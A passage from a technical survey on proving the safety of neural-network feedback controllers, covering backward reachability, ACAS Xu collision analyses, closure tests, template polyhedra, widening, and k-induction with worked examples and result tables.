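A backward search computes which states lead into the unsafe set within one period, then repeats the step from those states. Suppose states with |x| of at least 2 are unsafe. In the loop x′ = 1.02x, states with |x| of at least 1.961 lead into the unsafe set in one period, and the search reaches the initial state 1 after 36 steps. In the loop x′ = 0.9x, only states with |x| of at least 2.22 lead into the unsafe set, and those are already unsafe. The search finds no new states after one step, which proves the loop safe for all time.

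*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) describes a case where backward analysis works better than a forward enclosure. A vehicle passes an obstacle on the left from some initial positions and on the right from others. A single convex enclosure of its future positions has to span both routes, so it also covers the obstacle between them. Backward analysis looks for the states that lead into the obstacle, and the vehicle starts outside that set.

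A backward step is hard with a network in the loop because the network's command depends on the unknown earlier state. According to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), no scalable algorithm solves this problem directly. Its method bounds the earlier states with a box, found by minimising and maximising each state variable over all states whose successor lies in a given set.

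Such a box is sound for verifying avoidance because it contains every state that could lead to an unsafe one, but it is not sound for verifying arrival because some states in it may miss the target. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* therefore proposes searching for the largest part of the box whose forward enclosure lies entirely within the target.

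### Collisions in the early ACAS Xu networks

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, make backward steps easy by changing the controller slightly. They round the aircraft's relative position, speeds and headings to a grid each time before the network runs. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, and running it on every one gives its exact behaviour, however large the network is. For a fixed turn rate, the motion of the aircraft is linear in their positions and velocity components, so moving a set of states back by one second is a matrix multiplication.

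The search starts from every state in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other. A grid with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees divides these states into 1,267,200 sets, counting the five possible last commands and whether the aircraft are level or losing vertical separation. For each set, the program moves the aircraft back by one second, runs the networks on every grid cell the set touches, and keeps the cells where a network gives the assumed command. It repeats this until no cells are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which the system switches on.

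The search has no fixed horizon. If every branch dies out, the rounded system cannot reach a collision after any number of periods, provided the encounter starts outside that distance. In theory a branch could continue forever and the program would not halt, but Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

They usually found a collision within a minute. The rounding could have caused these collisions, so they replayed the encounters on the original networks, and the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second and the intruder at 1,100. The ownship has already cleared the intruder's path and would have avoided a collision without the system, but the system turns it back, and the aircraft come within 254 feet of each other.

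In another encounter, the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second and the collision happens after 159 seconds, so a 20-second analysis from the same starting point would miss it. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right just as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the network's input is the cause.

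Random simulation finds some of these collisions, but not the extreme ones. With both aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million random encounters. Over 150 million encounters, the fastest ownship in any collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. These collisions occur even with perfect sensors, an intruder that never turns and an ownship that follows advisories at once.

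When Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof doesn't apply to the original networks, although an operator could choose to fly the rounded version. It also checks for collisions only once a second, and at these speeds the aircraft can close by up to 2,400 feet between checks, so it could miss a collision. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. The collisions they found are valid without that extension, because the aircraft were too close at the moment of a check.

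### Whether the results conflict

| Study | Controller | Speeds in feet per second, ownship / intruder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer | HorizontalCAS | 200 / 185 | safe for all time |
| Clavière and colleagues | ACAS Xu prototype | 700 / 600 | 90.3 percent of initial states safe until the mission ends |
| Bak and Tran | ACAS Xu prototype | 100–1,200 / 0–1,200 | collisions found |
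| Bak and Tran | ACAS Xu prototype with rounded inputs | 1,000–1,200 / 0–1,200 | safe at sampled instants |
| Bak and Tran | ACAS Xu prototype with rounded inputs | 200 / 185 | safe at sampled instants |

These results are compatible because Julian and Kochenderfer proved their own networks safe at only one pair of speeds, and Bak and Tran also found no collision at those speeds (last row of the table). Bak and Tran's check took about a minute on their large server, or at most about two processor hours, compared with 227 processor hours for HorizontalCAS, though rounding the inputs makes the problem much easier.

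Clavière and colleagues studied the same prototype networks as Bak and Tran, but none of the collisions that Bak and Tran describe in detail occurs at 700 and 600 feet per second. Clavière and colleagues also start their encounters at 8,000 feet with no turn in progress, whereas an intruder first detected at 60,760 feet may reach the 8,000-foot circle while the ownship is already turning. Their proof doesn't cover that case. Conversely, the unavoidable head-on collision from 8,000 feet is weak evidence about a system that can normally act much earlier.

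### Closed-loop work since then

Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, defined ten closed-loop safety properties for aircraft at the same altitude and analysed them forward in time using star sets. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, say that this work allowed only a few hundred feet of uncertainty in position around specific test cases. They propose eight benchmarks of increasing difficulty. In the hardest, every speed, position and heading can vary, and they consider it too hard for verification tools.

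That hardest benchmark cannot be proved for aircraft at the same altitude, because the claim is false. In Sheikhi and Bak's simulations, about 8 in a million such encounters end in a collision when the intruder flies straight. When the intruder turns steadily in one direction, between 400 and 600 in a million do. The remaining task is to find the speeds and positions for which the networks are safe.

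The yearly closed-loop competition still includes VerticalCAS, as Sasaki and colleagues describe. ACAS Xu appears in a separate competition for verifying networks without the control loop. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists 186 ACAS Xu problems with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Each problem concerns a single execution of a network, for example whether it commands a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks, because a network can satisfy all of them and still steer the aircraft into a collision over the following minute.

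*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) takes a different approach to certification and tests it on HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. It treats the original table as the specification and adds a "safety net" that stores the cases where the network disagrees with the table and corrects them. In Julian and Kochenderfer's versions, the network's advisory matched the table's 97.9 percent of the time for HorizontalCAS and 94.9 percent for VerticalCAS, so only a small share of cases would need correcting.

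With the corrections in place, the controller is exactly as safe as the table. The table was calculated by balancing collision risk against unnecessary alerts, so some encounters may still carry a small risk of collision. Proving that the table never leads to a collision still requires a closed-loop analysis. A backward search like Bak and Tran's seems well suited to this, because a controller with rounded inputs already behaves like a large table.

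## Reachability analysis that continues until nothing new is reached

Julian and Kochenderfer could stop following HorizontalCAS after 115 seconds because no new cells were being reached, so their result holds for all time. Their grid had finitely many cells, so the set of reached cells had to stop growing eventually. The same test works for enclosures with real-valued bounds, which need no grid, but the computation is then not guaranteed to stop.

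### The closure test

Let X₀ be the initial set and X₁, X₂ and so on the enclosures a tool computes period by period, so that every successor of a state in X_t lies in X_{t+1}. Suppose that for some k

X_k ⊆ X₀ ∪ X₁ ∪ … ∪ X_{k−1},

and that none of these sets touches the unsafe set B. Then the loop is safe for ever.

To see why, let U be the union on the right. Any state in U lies in some X_t with t at most k − 1, so its successor lies in X_{t+1}. If t + 1 is less than k, X_{t+1} is part of U. If t + 1 equals k, the successor lies in X_k, which is inside U. The successor is in U in both cases. Since every run starts in U, no run leaves it, and U contains no unsafe state. U is therefore an invariant, which the tool found by continuing a bounded analysis.

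If the tool has also enclosed the motion between samples during the first k periods and found it safe, the motion in all later periods is safe too, because each of them starts from a state in U. The proof requires every period to follow the same rules, so the state must include any command still in force and any memory the network has, and the limits on the disturbance must not change over time.

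In the simplest case, the reachable set X_k lies inside the initial set, so X_k ⊆ X₀. This happens after one period for the loop x′ = 0.9x. For the rotating square, it happens after two periods with zonotopes but never with boxes. Comparing X_k with the union of all earlier sets also covers loops that settle outside their initial set.

A less precise enclosure can make this test succeed where an exact one fails. Take the loop x′ = 0.5x + 1 with x starting in [0, 1], where a state is unsafe when x is at least 3. The exact reachable sets are [0, 1], [1, 1.5], [1.5, 1.75] and so on. They approach 2 without reaching it, so every period adds new states and the test never succeeds, although the loop is safe. If the tool rounds each set outwards to one decimal, the sets are [0, 1], [1, 1.5], [1.5, 1.8], [1.7, 1.9], [1.8, 2.0] and [1.9, 2.0]. The last set adds no new states, so the analysis proves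 the loop safe at period 5.

### One optimisation per direction

Bacci and colleagues apply the closure test to sets called template polyhedra. A template is a list of directions that the user chooses in advance. Each direction is a weighted sum of the state variables, such as x, −x or x − y, and a template polyhedron has one upper limit for each direction. Boxes and octagons are special cases. Octagons limit each variable and the sums and differences of pairs of variables. A template may leave some variables unlimited, in which case the set extends to infinity along those variables.

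Their controllers choose from a short list of actions, such as accelerating or braking, by taking the action with the highest network output. For each polyhedron P in the current enclosure, each action a and each direction δ, a mixed-integer solver handles one problem:

maximise ⟨δ, x′⟩ subject to x ∈ P, the network choosing a in state x, and x′ = f(x, a) + c.

Here ⟨δ, x′⟩ is the weighted sum for the next state, f is the plant's equation and c is any allowed disturbance. The network may also receive measurements with a bounded error, which the solver can choose. The maximum becomes the new polyhedron's limit in direction δ. Each problem contains only one execution of the network, with at most 128 ReLUs in these experiments, so the problems don't get larger as the horizon grows.

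Suppose a car follows another at a gap of 10 to 12 metres, driving up to 1 metre per second faster, and its network brakes when the gap is below 11 metres and accelerates otherwise. Braking or accelerating changes the car's speed by 0.1 metres per second in each 0.1-second period. After one period of braking, the gap is between 9.9 and 11 metres and the speed difference is at most 0.9. After one period of accelerating, the speed difference can be 1.1, but the gap is at least 10.9. Keeping these cases as two separate polyhedra excludes a car at a gap of 9.9 metres driving 1.1 metres per second faster, which a single box around both would include.

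Non-linear plants need an additional approximation. Bacci and colleagues divide the range of the relevant variables into small intervals, bound the non-linear function on each one, and let the solver pick the interval.

Checking for closure takes little computation when all polyhedra share a template, because one polyhedron lies inside another if none of its limits exceeds the other's corresponding limit. The procedure reports "safe" on closure and gives an inconclusive answer if an enclosure touches B. If neither happens, it runs forever.

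### Why the shape decides the outcome

In the cruise control example of Bacci and colleagues, the network controls a car following a lead car that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. They analysed the same network with three kinds of sets, and only one kind gave a proof.

Boxes produced a false crash because they bound each car's position separately. Suppose the lead car is between 200 and 210 metres, and the rear car is always 5 to 15 metres behind it. The rear car is then between 185 and 205 metres. The smallest box around these states includes the lead car at 200 and the rear car at 205, which counts as a crash even though the cars are never less than 5 metres apart.

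Octagons limit the difference between the cars' positions, so they avoided the false crash. But they also limit the positions themselves, and the lead car moves 2.8 metres further down the road every period. Each new octagon contains positions that no earlier one did, so the analysis never finishes. An exact computation would not finish either.

The third template has eight directions, which give upper and lower limits for the gap, the difference in speed, the lead car's speed and the following car's acceleration. It doesn't limit position, so each polyhedron covers the whole road. If the cars have a gap of 10 metres now and had the same gap and speeds earlier, the earlier polyhedron already includes the current state, wherever the cars are. With this template, the analysis eventually found no states outside the polyhedra it had already computed.

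Dropping the limit on position is always sound because removing a limit can only enlarge the set. It loses no useful precision here because the network's only inputs are the gap and its own car's speed. If the network also received the position, the solver would have to consider its behaviour at every position on an endless road, and an unusual output at kilometre 5,000 could make the proof fail. Someone who understands the plant has to choose the template, and Bacci and colleagues leave its automatic refinement to future work.

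### Results on three control problems

Bacci and colleagues trained several agents for each of three tasks and gave the verifier up to 300 seconds per agent. In the first task, the agent keeps a ball bouncing by hitting it downwards. The second is cruise control, with either exact measurements or errors of up to 0.05 metres in the gap and 0.05 metres per second in the speed. In the third, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole on it within 12 degrees of upright. The averages cover only the agents for which the verifier found a proof.

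| Task | Sets | Agents proved safe | Average period of closure | Average computing time | Longest training episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s | 1,000 periods |
| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 s | 1,000 periods |
| Cruise control, exact measurements | custom template | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s | 1,000 periods |
| Cruise control, error up to 0.05 | custom template | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s | 1,000 periods |
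| Cart-pole, period 0.001 s | custom template | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s | 8,000 periods |
| Cart-pole, period 0.02 s | custom template | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s | 8,000 periods |

Boxes and octagons failed on every cruise control and cart-pole agent. A simpler method also failed on all of them. It first computes, from the network alone, the range of measurements for which the network can choose each action.

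The drop from 20 agents to 5 may reflect a loss of safety under small errors, as Bacci and colleagues interpret it. But the table counts only agents proved safe, and an agent without a proof may still be safe. Measurement errors also enlarge the enclosures, which can make a proof fail for a safe agent, and any run that needs more than 300 seconds counts as a failure. Finding a crash for any of the other 17 agents would show that agent is unsafe.

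The cruise control numbers in the paper can't all be right. The starting gap can be as small as 30 metres, and the following car starts at 36 metres per second while the car ahead drives at 28. The following car can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 80 periods to match the other car's speed, and the gap shrinks by more than 32 metres in that time. No agent could avoid a crash when the gap starts at 30 metres. Either the experiments used values other than those printed, or the 20 proofs are wrong. The explanation of why boxes and octagons fail doesn't depend on these values.

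The cart-pole proofs also cover less than they appear to. Bacci and colleagues let the cart roll any distance, whereas the usual version of the task ends when it leaves its track. Their template bounds only the pole's angle and angular velocity, but the network also takes the cart's position and speed as inputs. Because these inputs are unbounded, a neuron's value can exceed any constant M in the solver's encoding of the ReLU, and the encoding then excludes that state. As published, the proofs therefore hold only while the cart stays in the (perhaps enormous) region where no neuron exceeds M.

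Closure proofs for cart-pole agents that acted every 0.001 seconds took fewer control periods and less computing time than proofs for those that acted every 0.02 seconds. Short control periods make bounded proofs harder by adding steps, but this matters less for a closure proof, which doesn't have to cover a fixed number of seconds. A controller that corrects the pole more often also lets it drift less between corrections, which probably helps the sets close early. With only six agents per setting, though, the difference between four proofs and three means little.

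### Safety beyond the training episode

In every row of the table, the sets closed on average well before the end of a full training episode. For cruise control with exact measurements, the verifier analysed an average of 467 periods to obtain a proof for unlimited time. A bounded proof for one episode would have needed 1,000 periods and established less.

The figure of 467 periods is an average over the agents that passed. It is known only once the sets have closed, and it depends on the template as well as the agent, so it doesn't establish a sufficient length for a simulation or a bounded proof.

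Good behaviour during training did not guarantee a proof either. Some cruise control agents earned one point per period without a crash, and Bacci and colleagues verified them only once their average score reached the maximum of 1,000, which meant that every test episode had ended without a crash. Agents with a more complicated reward had to reach a lower threshold. Two of the 22 agents had no proof after 300 seconds. Each may be like the loop x′ = 1.02x, which stays safe only for the length of its training episodes, or it may always be safe but too hard to verify with this template.

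### Forcing the analysis to halt

Ordinary software has the same problem, since a program loop can also run for an unknown number of rounds. Abstract interpretation, the theory of analysing programs through enclosures of their possible states, has a standard remedy called widening. *A minimalistic look at widening operators* (2009) explains that the analysis extrapolates from the first few sets to a guess at the limit, then checks whether the guess is stable. If it isn't, the analysis extrapolates again. The rules for a widening operator ensure this happens only finitely many times.

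The simplest widening for intervals discards any limit that the next set goes past. In the loop x′ = 0.5x + 1, the first two sets are [0, 1] and [1, 1.5]. The second set stays above the lower limit of 0 but goes past the upper limit of 1, so widening produces [0, ∞). Every successor of a state in this set is also in it, so the analysis halts at once. But the set contains unsafe states, so the result is inconclusive.

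A gentler version moves the limit to the next value on a prepared list, for example 5, 10, 20 and finally infinity. The set becomes [0, 5]. Its successors lie in [1, 3.5], so it is an invariant, but it still overlaps the unsafe states from 3 upwards. The analysis can then shrink the set by keeping only the initial states and the successors of the current set, which gives [0, 3.5] and then [0, 2.75]. That set is safe, which completes the proof. Program analysts call this shrinking step narrowing, and *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* uses it after widening to recover precision. Narrowing wouldn't have helped with [0, ∞), because an infinite upper limit stays infinite when halved.

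*Applications of Polyhedral Computations to the Analysis and Verification* says that forcing termination usually reduces precision, and that designing a good widening for a particular application is difficult. In cruise control, for example, the proof needs widening to remove the limits on position. Widening an octagon would do this, because it removes every limit that has moved. But the following car starts out faster, so the smallest possible gap also shrinks in the first period. Widening at that point would remove the limit on the gap too, and the set would then include crashes.

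One can postpone widening until the gap has settled. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) describes a related technique for program loops, which is to analyse the first k rounds separately before merging any sets. Bacci and colleagues avoid the difficulty with a custom template, in which the user removes the limits on position before the analysis starts and keeps the limit on the gap throughout. But their procedure has no widening step to force it to halt.

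### Methods since 2021

Most verification tools still don't attempt proofs for unlimited time. The table of tools in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) has only three entries that cover more than one network decision. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a direct follow-up to the 2021 method, reuses that method's template polyhedra for controllers that choose actions at random, but returns to proofs over a fixed number of periods.

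Hosseini and colleagues extend unbounded verification to networks with memory and to several agents acting at once. Their specifications can cover more than safety, such as whether an agent reaches its target and stays there long enough. One of their three procedures unrolls the loop, another looks for runs that return to an earlier state, and the third looks for inductive invariants. These procedures require piecewise-linear systems or piecewise-linear approximations, whereas the 2021 method can enclose sines and polynomials directly.

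Interval methods have made the most progress with controllers whose commands vary continuously. These methods start from a candidate set and check whether the motion on its boundary points inwards, instead of following the loop from its initial states. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) applies this check to boxes in continuous time. Once one box passes, the same equations produce a family of invariant boxes, each inside the one before.

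But for many mechanical systems, no box can pass. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2024) gives the example of an object with position p and velocity v whose controller sets the acceleration u. At the corner p = 1, v = 1 of the box where both p and v lie between −1 and 1, the object is already moving outwards. No controller can stop it from leaving, because u directly changes only the velocity.

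Adding the condition that p + v lies between −1 and 1 cuts off this corner. With u = −2p − 3v, one can check the remaining boundary by hand:

- Where p = 1, the new condition forces v to be at most 0, so the position isn't increasing.
- Where v = 1, p lies between −1 and 0, so u is at most −1 and the velocity is falling.
- Where p + v = 1, the sum changes at the rate v + u = −2(p + v) = −2, so it is falling too.

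The opposite sides are mirror images, so no run can leave the region. One extra direction made the proof possible, as the gap between the cars did in the cruise control example.

Harapanahalli and Coogan check all sides at once with interval bounds and reward the network during training for passing. They obtained invariant sets for lines of up to 28 vehicles (56 state variables), with an uncertainty of 10 percent in each vehicle's acceleration. The 2021 experiments had at most six variables. The 28-vehicle case took about 25 minutes, including setup. On a Segway model with three variables, the method took 150 seconds, compared with 2,758 seconds for an earlier method that samples the boundary, but it produced an invariant set with only about a hundredth of the volume. A proof covers only runs that start inside the set, so a small set may exclude many states the Segway will encounter. The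 equations also model the network as acting continuously, so the results don't directly cover digital controllers.

*Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a controller to keep the state inside a region that need not be convex. Training succeeded after 625 iterations on a double integrator, the same position-and-velocity system in discrete time. The method needs a region that some controller can keep the state in, and it is unclear how to find one for general non-linear plants.

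Two recent methods search for controlled invariant sets for plants that are themselves described by neural networks. A set is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some allowed command keeps the next state in the set. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (2025) divides the states into a grid and uses mixed-integer programming, so it handles only piecewise-linear networks. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) also handles smooth activation functions and plants described partly by ordinary equations and partly by a network.

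Ye and colleagues start with all allowed states, divided into boxes. For each box, they look for one command that is guaranteed to lead from every state in the box back into the remaining set. If they find none, they split the box, or discard it if it is already smaller than a chosen width. They repeat this until no more boxes disappear. The minimum width allows only finitely many possible sets, and the set only shrinks, so the procedure always halts. However, it may return an empty set. For x′ = 1.02x, where the command is fixed, it would discard boxes from the outside inwards until none remained, because the only invariant set that avoids the unsafe states is the single point 0, which no box with a positive width can represent.

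In a lane-keeping example with two state variables, the finest grid took under four seconds. Another two-variable example, with a 768-neuron network, took between 80 seconds and 34 minutes depending on the grid. The result shows that safe commands exist, but a given neural network controller might not output them. Ye and colleagues suggest using such sets in safety filters, which replace any command that would take the system out of the set. Such a filter can keep an unverified controller safe for unlimited time, provided the learned model of the plant is accurate.

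## Inductive invariants and k-induction

The closure test builds an invariant by following the loop forward from its initial states. One can also propose a set I first, by any means at all, and then check whether it proves the loop safe. With F(x) again standing for the state one period after x, the set has to meet three conditions:

1. It contains every initial state: X₀ ⊆ I.
2. One period never leads out of it: if x ∈ I, then F(x) ∈ I.
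3. It contains no unsafe state: I ∩ B = ∅.

Every run then starts in I and is in I at every sampling instant, so it is never unsafe at those instants. Such a set is an inductive invariant. The motion between samples needs a separate check, but checking one period from every state in I covers all later periods too.

Only condition 2 involves the network, and only for one execution. Checking it takes one copy of the network and the result holds for any number of periods, whereas unrolling the loop for 50 periods takes 50 copies and proves nothing about period 51. However, the check has to cover all of I, including states that no run ever reaches, and it fails if the loop leaves I from any of them.

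The simplest candidate for I is the set of all safe states, but it often fails condition 2. In the rotating loop from the section on enclosures, each period turns the state by 45 degrees and multiplies its distance from the origin by 0.8. A state is unsafe when either variable has a magnitude of at least 2. The state (1.9, 1.9) is safe, but one period moves it to (0, 2.15), which is unsafe, so the set of safe states is not an invariant. The loop is still safe because every run starts within 1.41 of the origin and spirals inwards, so no run comes near (1.9, 1.9).

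### Induction over k periods

An octagon solved this problem earlier, but somebody had to find it. k-induction keeps the set of safe states and asks for a longer history instead. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, describe the method for digital circuits. It has two parts:

- The base case shows that the first k states of every run are safe.
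- The induction step shows that any k consecutive safe states, starting anywhere, lead to another safe state.

If both parts hold, no run can become unsafe. The base case rules out an unsafe state among the first k, so a run's first unsafe state would have to come directly after k safe states, and the induction step rules that out.

The base case is an ordinary bounded check. The induction step uses the same unrolled formula without the condition that the run starts in X₀, so it also needs k copies of the network.

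For the rotating loop, k = 2 is enough. Two periods rotate the state by 90 degrees and multiply its distance from the origin by 0.64, so if both variables are below 2 in magnitude, both are below 1.28 two periods later. The initial square and its image after one period are also safe, which completes the proof. The safe states whose successors are also safe form an octagon, given by |x| < 2, |y| < 2, |x + y| < 3.54 and |x − y| < 3.54, which the loop can't leave. The proof implies this invariant, so nobody has to specify it in advance. In the same way, any successful k-induction yields an ordinary invariant, the set of safe states that remain safe for k − 1 more periods.

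Induction can also be far shorter than an exhaustive search. The TU Graz course slides *Verifying Reachability Properties with 𝑘-induction* (2026) describe a counter that runs from 0 to n and then restarts. A search that stops only when it finds no new states takes about n steps. Induction takes one step to show that the counter never exceeds n, because a counter at n goes to 0 and a counter below n goes to at most n.

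This basic version cannot prove some safe systems safe, however large k is. For example, a system may have a safe state that it never reaches, from which it could either stay put or move to an unsafe state. Because it could stay there for any number of steps, there is always a sequence of k safe states followed by an unsafe one. Sheeran and colleagues therefore consider only sequences in which no state repeats. They can still find any reachable unsafe state, because a shortest route to it never visits a state twice. A system with finitely many states has only finitely many such sequences, so their method eventually proves every safe finite-state system safe. They used it on circuit designs at the chip maker Xilinx, and most of their examples needed only a small k.

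### A safe loop that k-induction cannot prove

With real-valued states, ruling out repeats is not enough. Take the loop

x′ = ReLU(4x − 5),

with x starting in [0, 1] and every state above 2 unsafe. If x is at most 1, then 4x − 5 is at most −1, so the next state is 0. From 0 the loop goes to 0 again, so every run is safe.

The state 5/3 also maps to itself, but it is unstable because each period multiplies a nearby state's distance from it by four. A run that starts 0.01 above 5/3 goes through three safe states, 1.677, 1.707 and 1.827, and then reaches the unsafe state 2.307, so the induction step fails for k = 3. A run that starts a millionth above 5/3 goes through ten safe states before it reaches 2.715, so the induction step also fails for k = 10.

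For any k, one can choose a distance d with

4^(k−1) · d ≤ 1/3 < 4^k · d.

The run from 5/3 + d then has exactly k safe states before it passes 2. All its states are different, so the ban on repeats doesn't exclude it, and k-induction fails for every k.

If the state were a double-precision number, k-induction would succeed at k = 28, because the closest such number above 5/3 leads to an unsafe state after 27 safe ones, and no other takes longer to reach one. This agrees with what Sheeran and colleagues proved about finite-state machines, but the state of a physical plant is not rounded to double precision.

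The invariant [0, 1] proves safety in one step because it is the initial set, all its successors equal 0, and it contains nothing above 2. The interval from 0 to c also works for any c between 1 and 5/3. k-induction does not find this proof because its induction step does not use the initial states. A backward search from the unsafe set does not use them either. It adds the states above 1.75, then those above 1.6875, and continues towards 5/3 without terminating. The closure test starts from the initial states and succeeds after one period.

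Trained controllers probably have boundaries like this one. A cart-pole agent can catch a tilting pole from some states and not from others, and if a run starts very close to the boundary between them, the pole may stay upright for a long time before it falls. If part of that boundary lies among the safe states, raising k won't help, and the proof needs a set that contains no states on or near the boundary.

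### k-induction on learned policies

Amir, Schapira and Katz applied k-induction to learned policies in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their tool, whiRL 2.0, extends Eliyahu and colleagues' tool, and they tested it on the same three controllers. whiRL 2.0 alternates between a bounded search for a violation and an induction step, raising k until one of them succeeds or time runs out.

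Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data, and the goal was to prove that this rate eventually falls when many packets get lost. The solver looks for k consecutive states, starting anywhere, in which the rate does not fall. If there are none, the rate falls at least once in every k states, however long the run. After about four and a half hours, the solver found none for k = 5. Eliyahu and colleagues had looked for endless cycles, and their solver gave no answer at k = 9 after 24 hours. If the network and conditions are the same, the proof for five consecutive states makes those longer searches unnecessary.

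Aurora suits this method unusually well. Its designers want it to recover from any situation, so every state counts as an initial state, and the solver can't return a spurious counterexample that starts from an unreachable one. The network's input contains the last ten measurements, so consecutive inputs share nine of them. The tool adds equalities between the shared measurements to the formula, which leaves the solver far fewer combinations to try.

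The second Aurora proof took a few seconds at k = 2, but it is unclear what it proves. According to the paper, it shows that Aurora eventually raises its rate on an excellent connection, yet Eliyahu and colleagues had already found a two-state cycle in which the rate never rises. The proof may be of the weaker claim that the rate doesn't stay constant, which their search had left open, or it may be for a different network.

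k-induction with k = 1 was enough to prove that the video controller Pensieve lowers the resolution when downloads are slow and the buffer is nearly empty. The proof took about 20 minutes. It appears to assume that the last eight segments all took the same time to download, with times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. If so, the proof doesn't cover connections whose speed varies.

Amir and colleagues analyzed a single execution of the network in the job scheduler DeepRM, letting the inputs for free processors and memory take any value. They proved that when all waiting jobs are identical, the network always ranks starting job 2 above waiting, even if the machines have no room for it, so the earlier counterexamples for DeepRM were not rare cases.

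whiRL 2.0 also searches for invariants, though the user has to choose the form. For example, the user asks how much higher the sending rate has to be than the rate of arrival before Aurora always slows down. The tool tries a threshold, asks the solver for a counterexample, and moves the threshold up or down by halves until it has located the tipping point. This takes seconds. The resulting thresholds describe a single decision of the network, so they help with a proof about the loop but do not replace one.

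They also revealed differences between several copies of Aurora that Amir and colleagues had trained to similar scores. For some copies, every failure to slow down occurred when the highest recent ratio of sending to arrival was at least twice the lowest. For others, the failures depended on how large the ratios were, regardless of the proportion between them.

### Splitting the check between network and plant

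Condition 2 is hard for existing solvers even though it covers a single period. An SMT solver, a general solver for logic and arithmetic, can handle the plant's equations but struggles with a large network. Network verifiers have the opposite problem. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) splits the condition so that the SMT solver handles the plant and the network verifier handles the network.

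A statement about states and commands, called the bridge, connects the two parts. The network verifier shows that every state in I, paired with the network's command for that state, satisfies the bridge. The SMT solver shows that whenever a state and a command satisfy the bridge, the plant's next state lies in I. Together, these results give condition 2.

The bridge has to record which commands go with which states. Take the worked example x′ = 1.1x + u with u = −0.2x and the candidate I = [−1, 1]. If the bridge records only that u lies in [−0.2, 0.2], the next state could be as large as 1.3, and the check fails. Cutting the interval into four equal pieces solves this:

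| State | Command | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 0.1 to 0.2 | −1.0 to −0.35 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0.55 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.2 to −0.1 | 0.35 to 1.0 |

The algorithm of Zhou and Tripakis finds such pieces automatically. It starts with all of I and uses the network verifier to compute the range of commands. If all the next states lie in I, that piece is finished. If all of them lie outside, the candidate is not an invariant and the algorithm stops. Otherwise it halves the piece along every state variable and repeats the check on each smaller piece.

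The algorithm may never halt. With u = −0.1x, the loop is x′ = x and [−1, 1] is an invariant. But on a piece from 1 − h to 1, the separate ranges for state and command allow a next state of 1 + 0.1h. This exceeds 1 however narrow the piece is, so the algorithm keeps halving it.

In the case studies, a network steers a point across a plane towards a goal. The point starts in a square 0.1 wide and has to stay inside a larger rectangle. The candidate invariant is a rectangle slightly smaller than that one, with 28 times the area of the starting square. In a second version of the task, noise reduces each movement to between 50 and 100 percent of its commanded size. Zhou and Tripakis compared their method with the SMT solver Z3 alone, with a one-hour limit. The table shows times in seconds for five of the nine network sizes.

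| Neurons in each of two layers | Z3 alone, no noise | Split check, no noise | Z3 alone, noise | Split check, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 | 0.7 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 48 | 410 | 0.5 | 3,002 | 0.4 |
| 56 | 1,204 | 0.4 | over 3,600 | 0.5 |
| 128 | over 3,600 | 2.2 (not an invariant) | over 3,600 | 1.4 |
| 1,024 | over 3,600 | 1.9 | over 3,600 | 5.2 |

Zhou and Tripakis describe this as a reduction from hours or timeouts to seconds. The longest run that Z3 finished took 50 minutes, and with 64 or more neurons per layer it timed out in both versions of the task. Network size has little effect on the split check, because the number of pieces depends on how tightly the verifier can bound the commands.

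They also ran two enclosure tools, NNV and JuliaReach, on the version without noise. Both finished 50 periods within seconds, but each could not prove safety for two of the nine networks, which made three different networks in all. The split check proved all three safe for all time. It never passes an enclosure from one period to the next, so no error builds up.

The task is easy, though, because it has two state variables, the plant only adds the command to the position, and a person supplied the candidate. Halving each piece along every variable would produce far more pieces for a plant with many variables.

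### When the check fails

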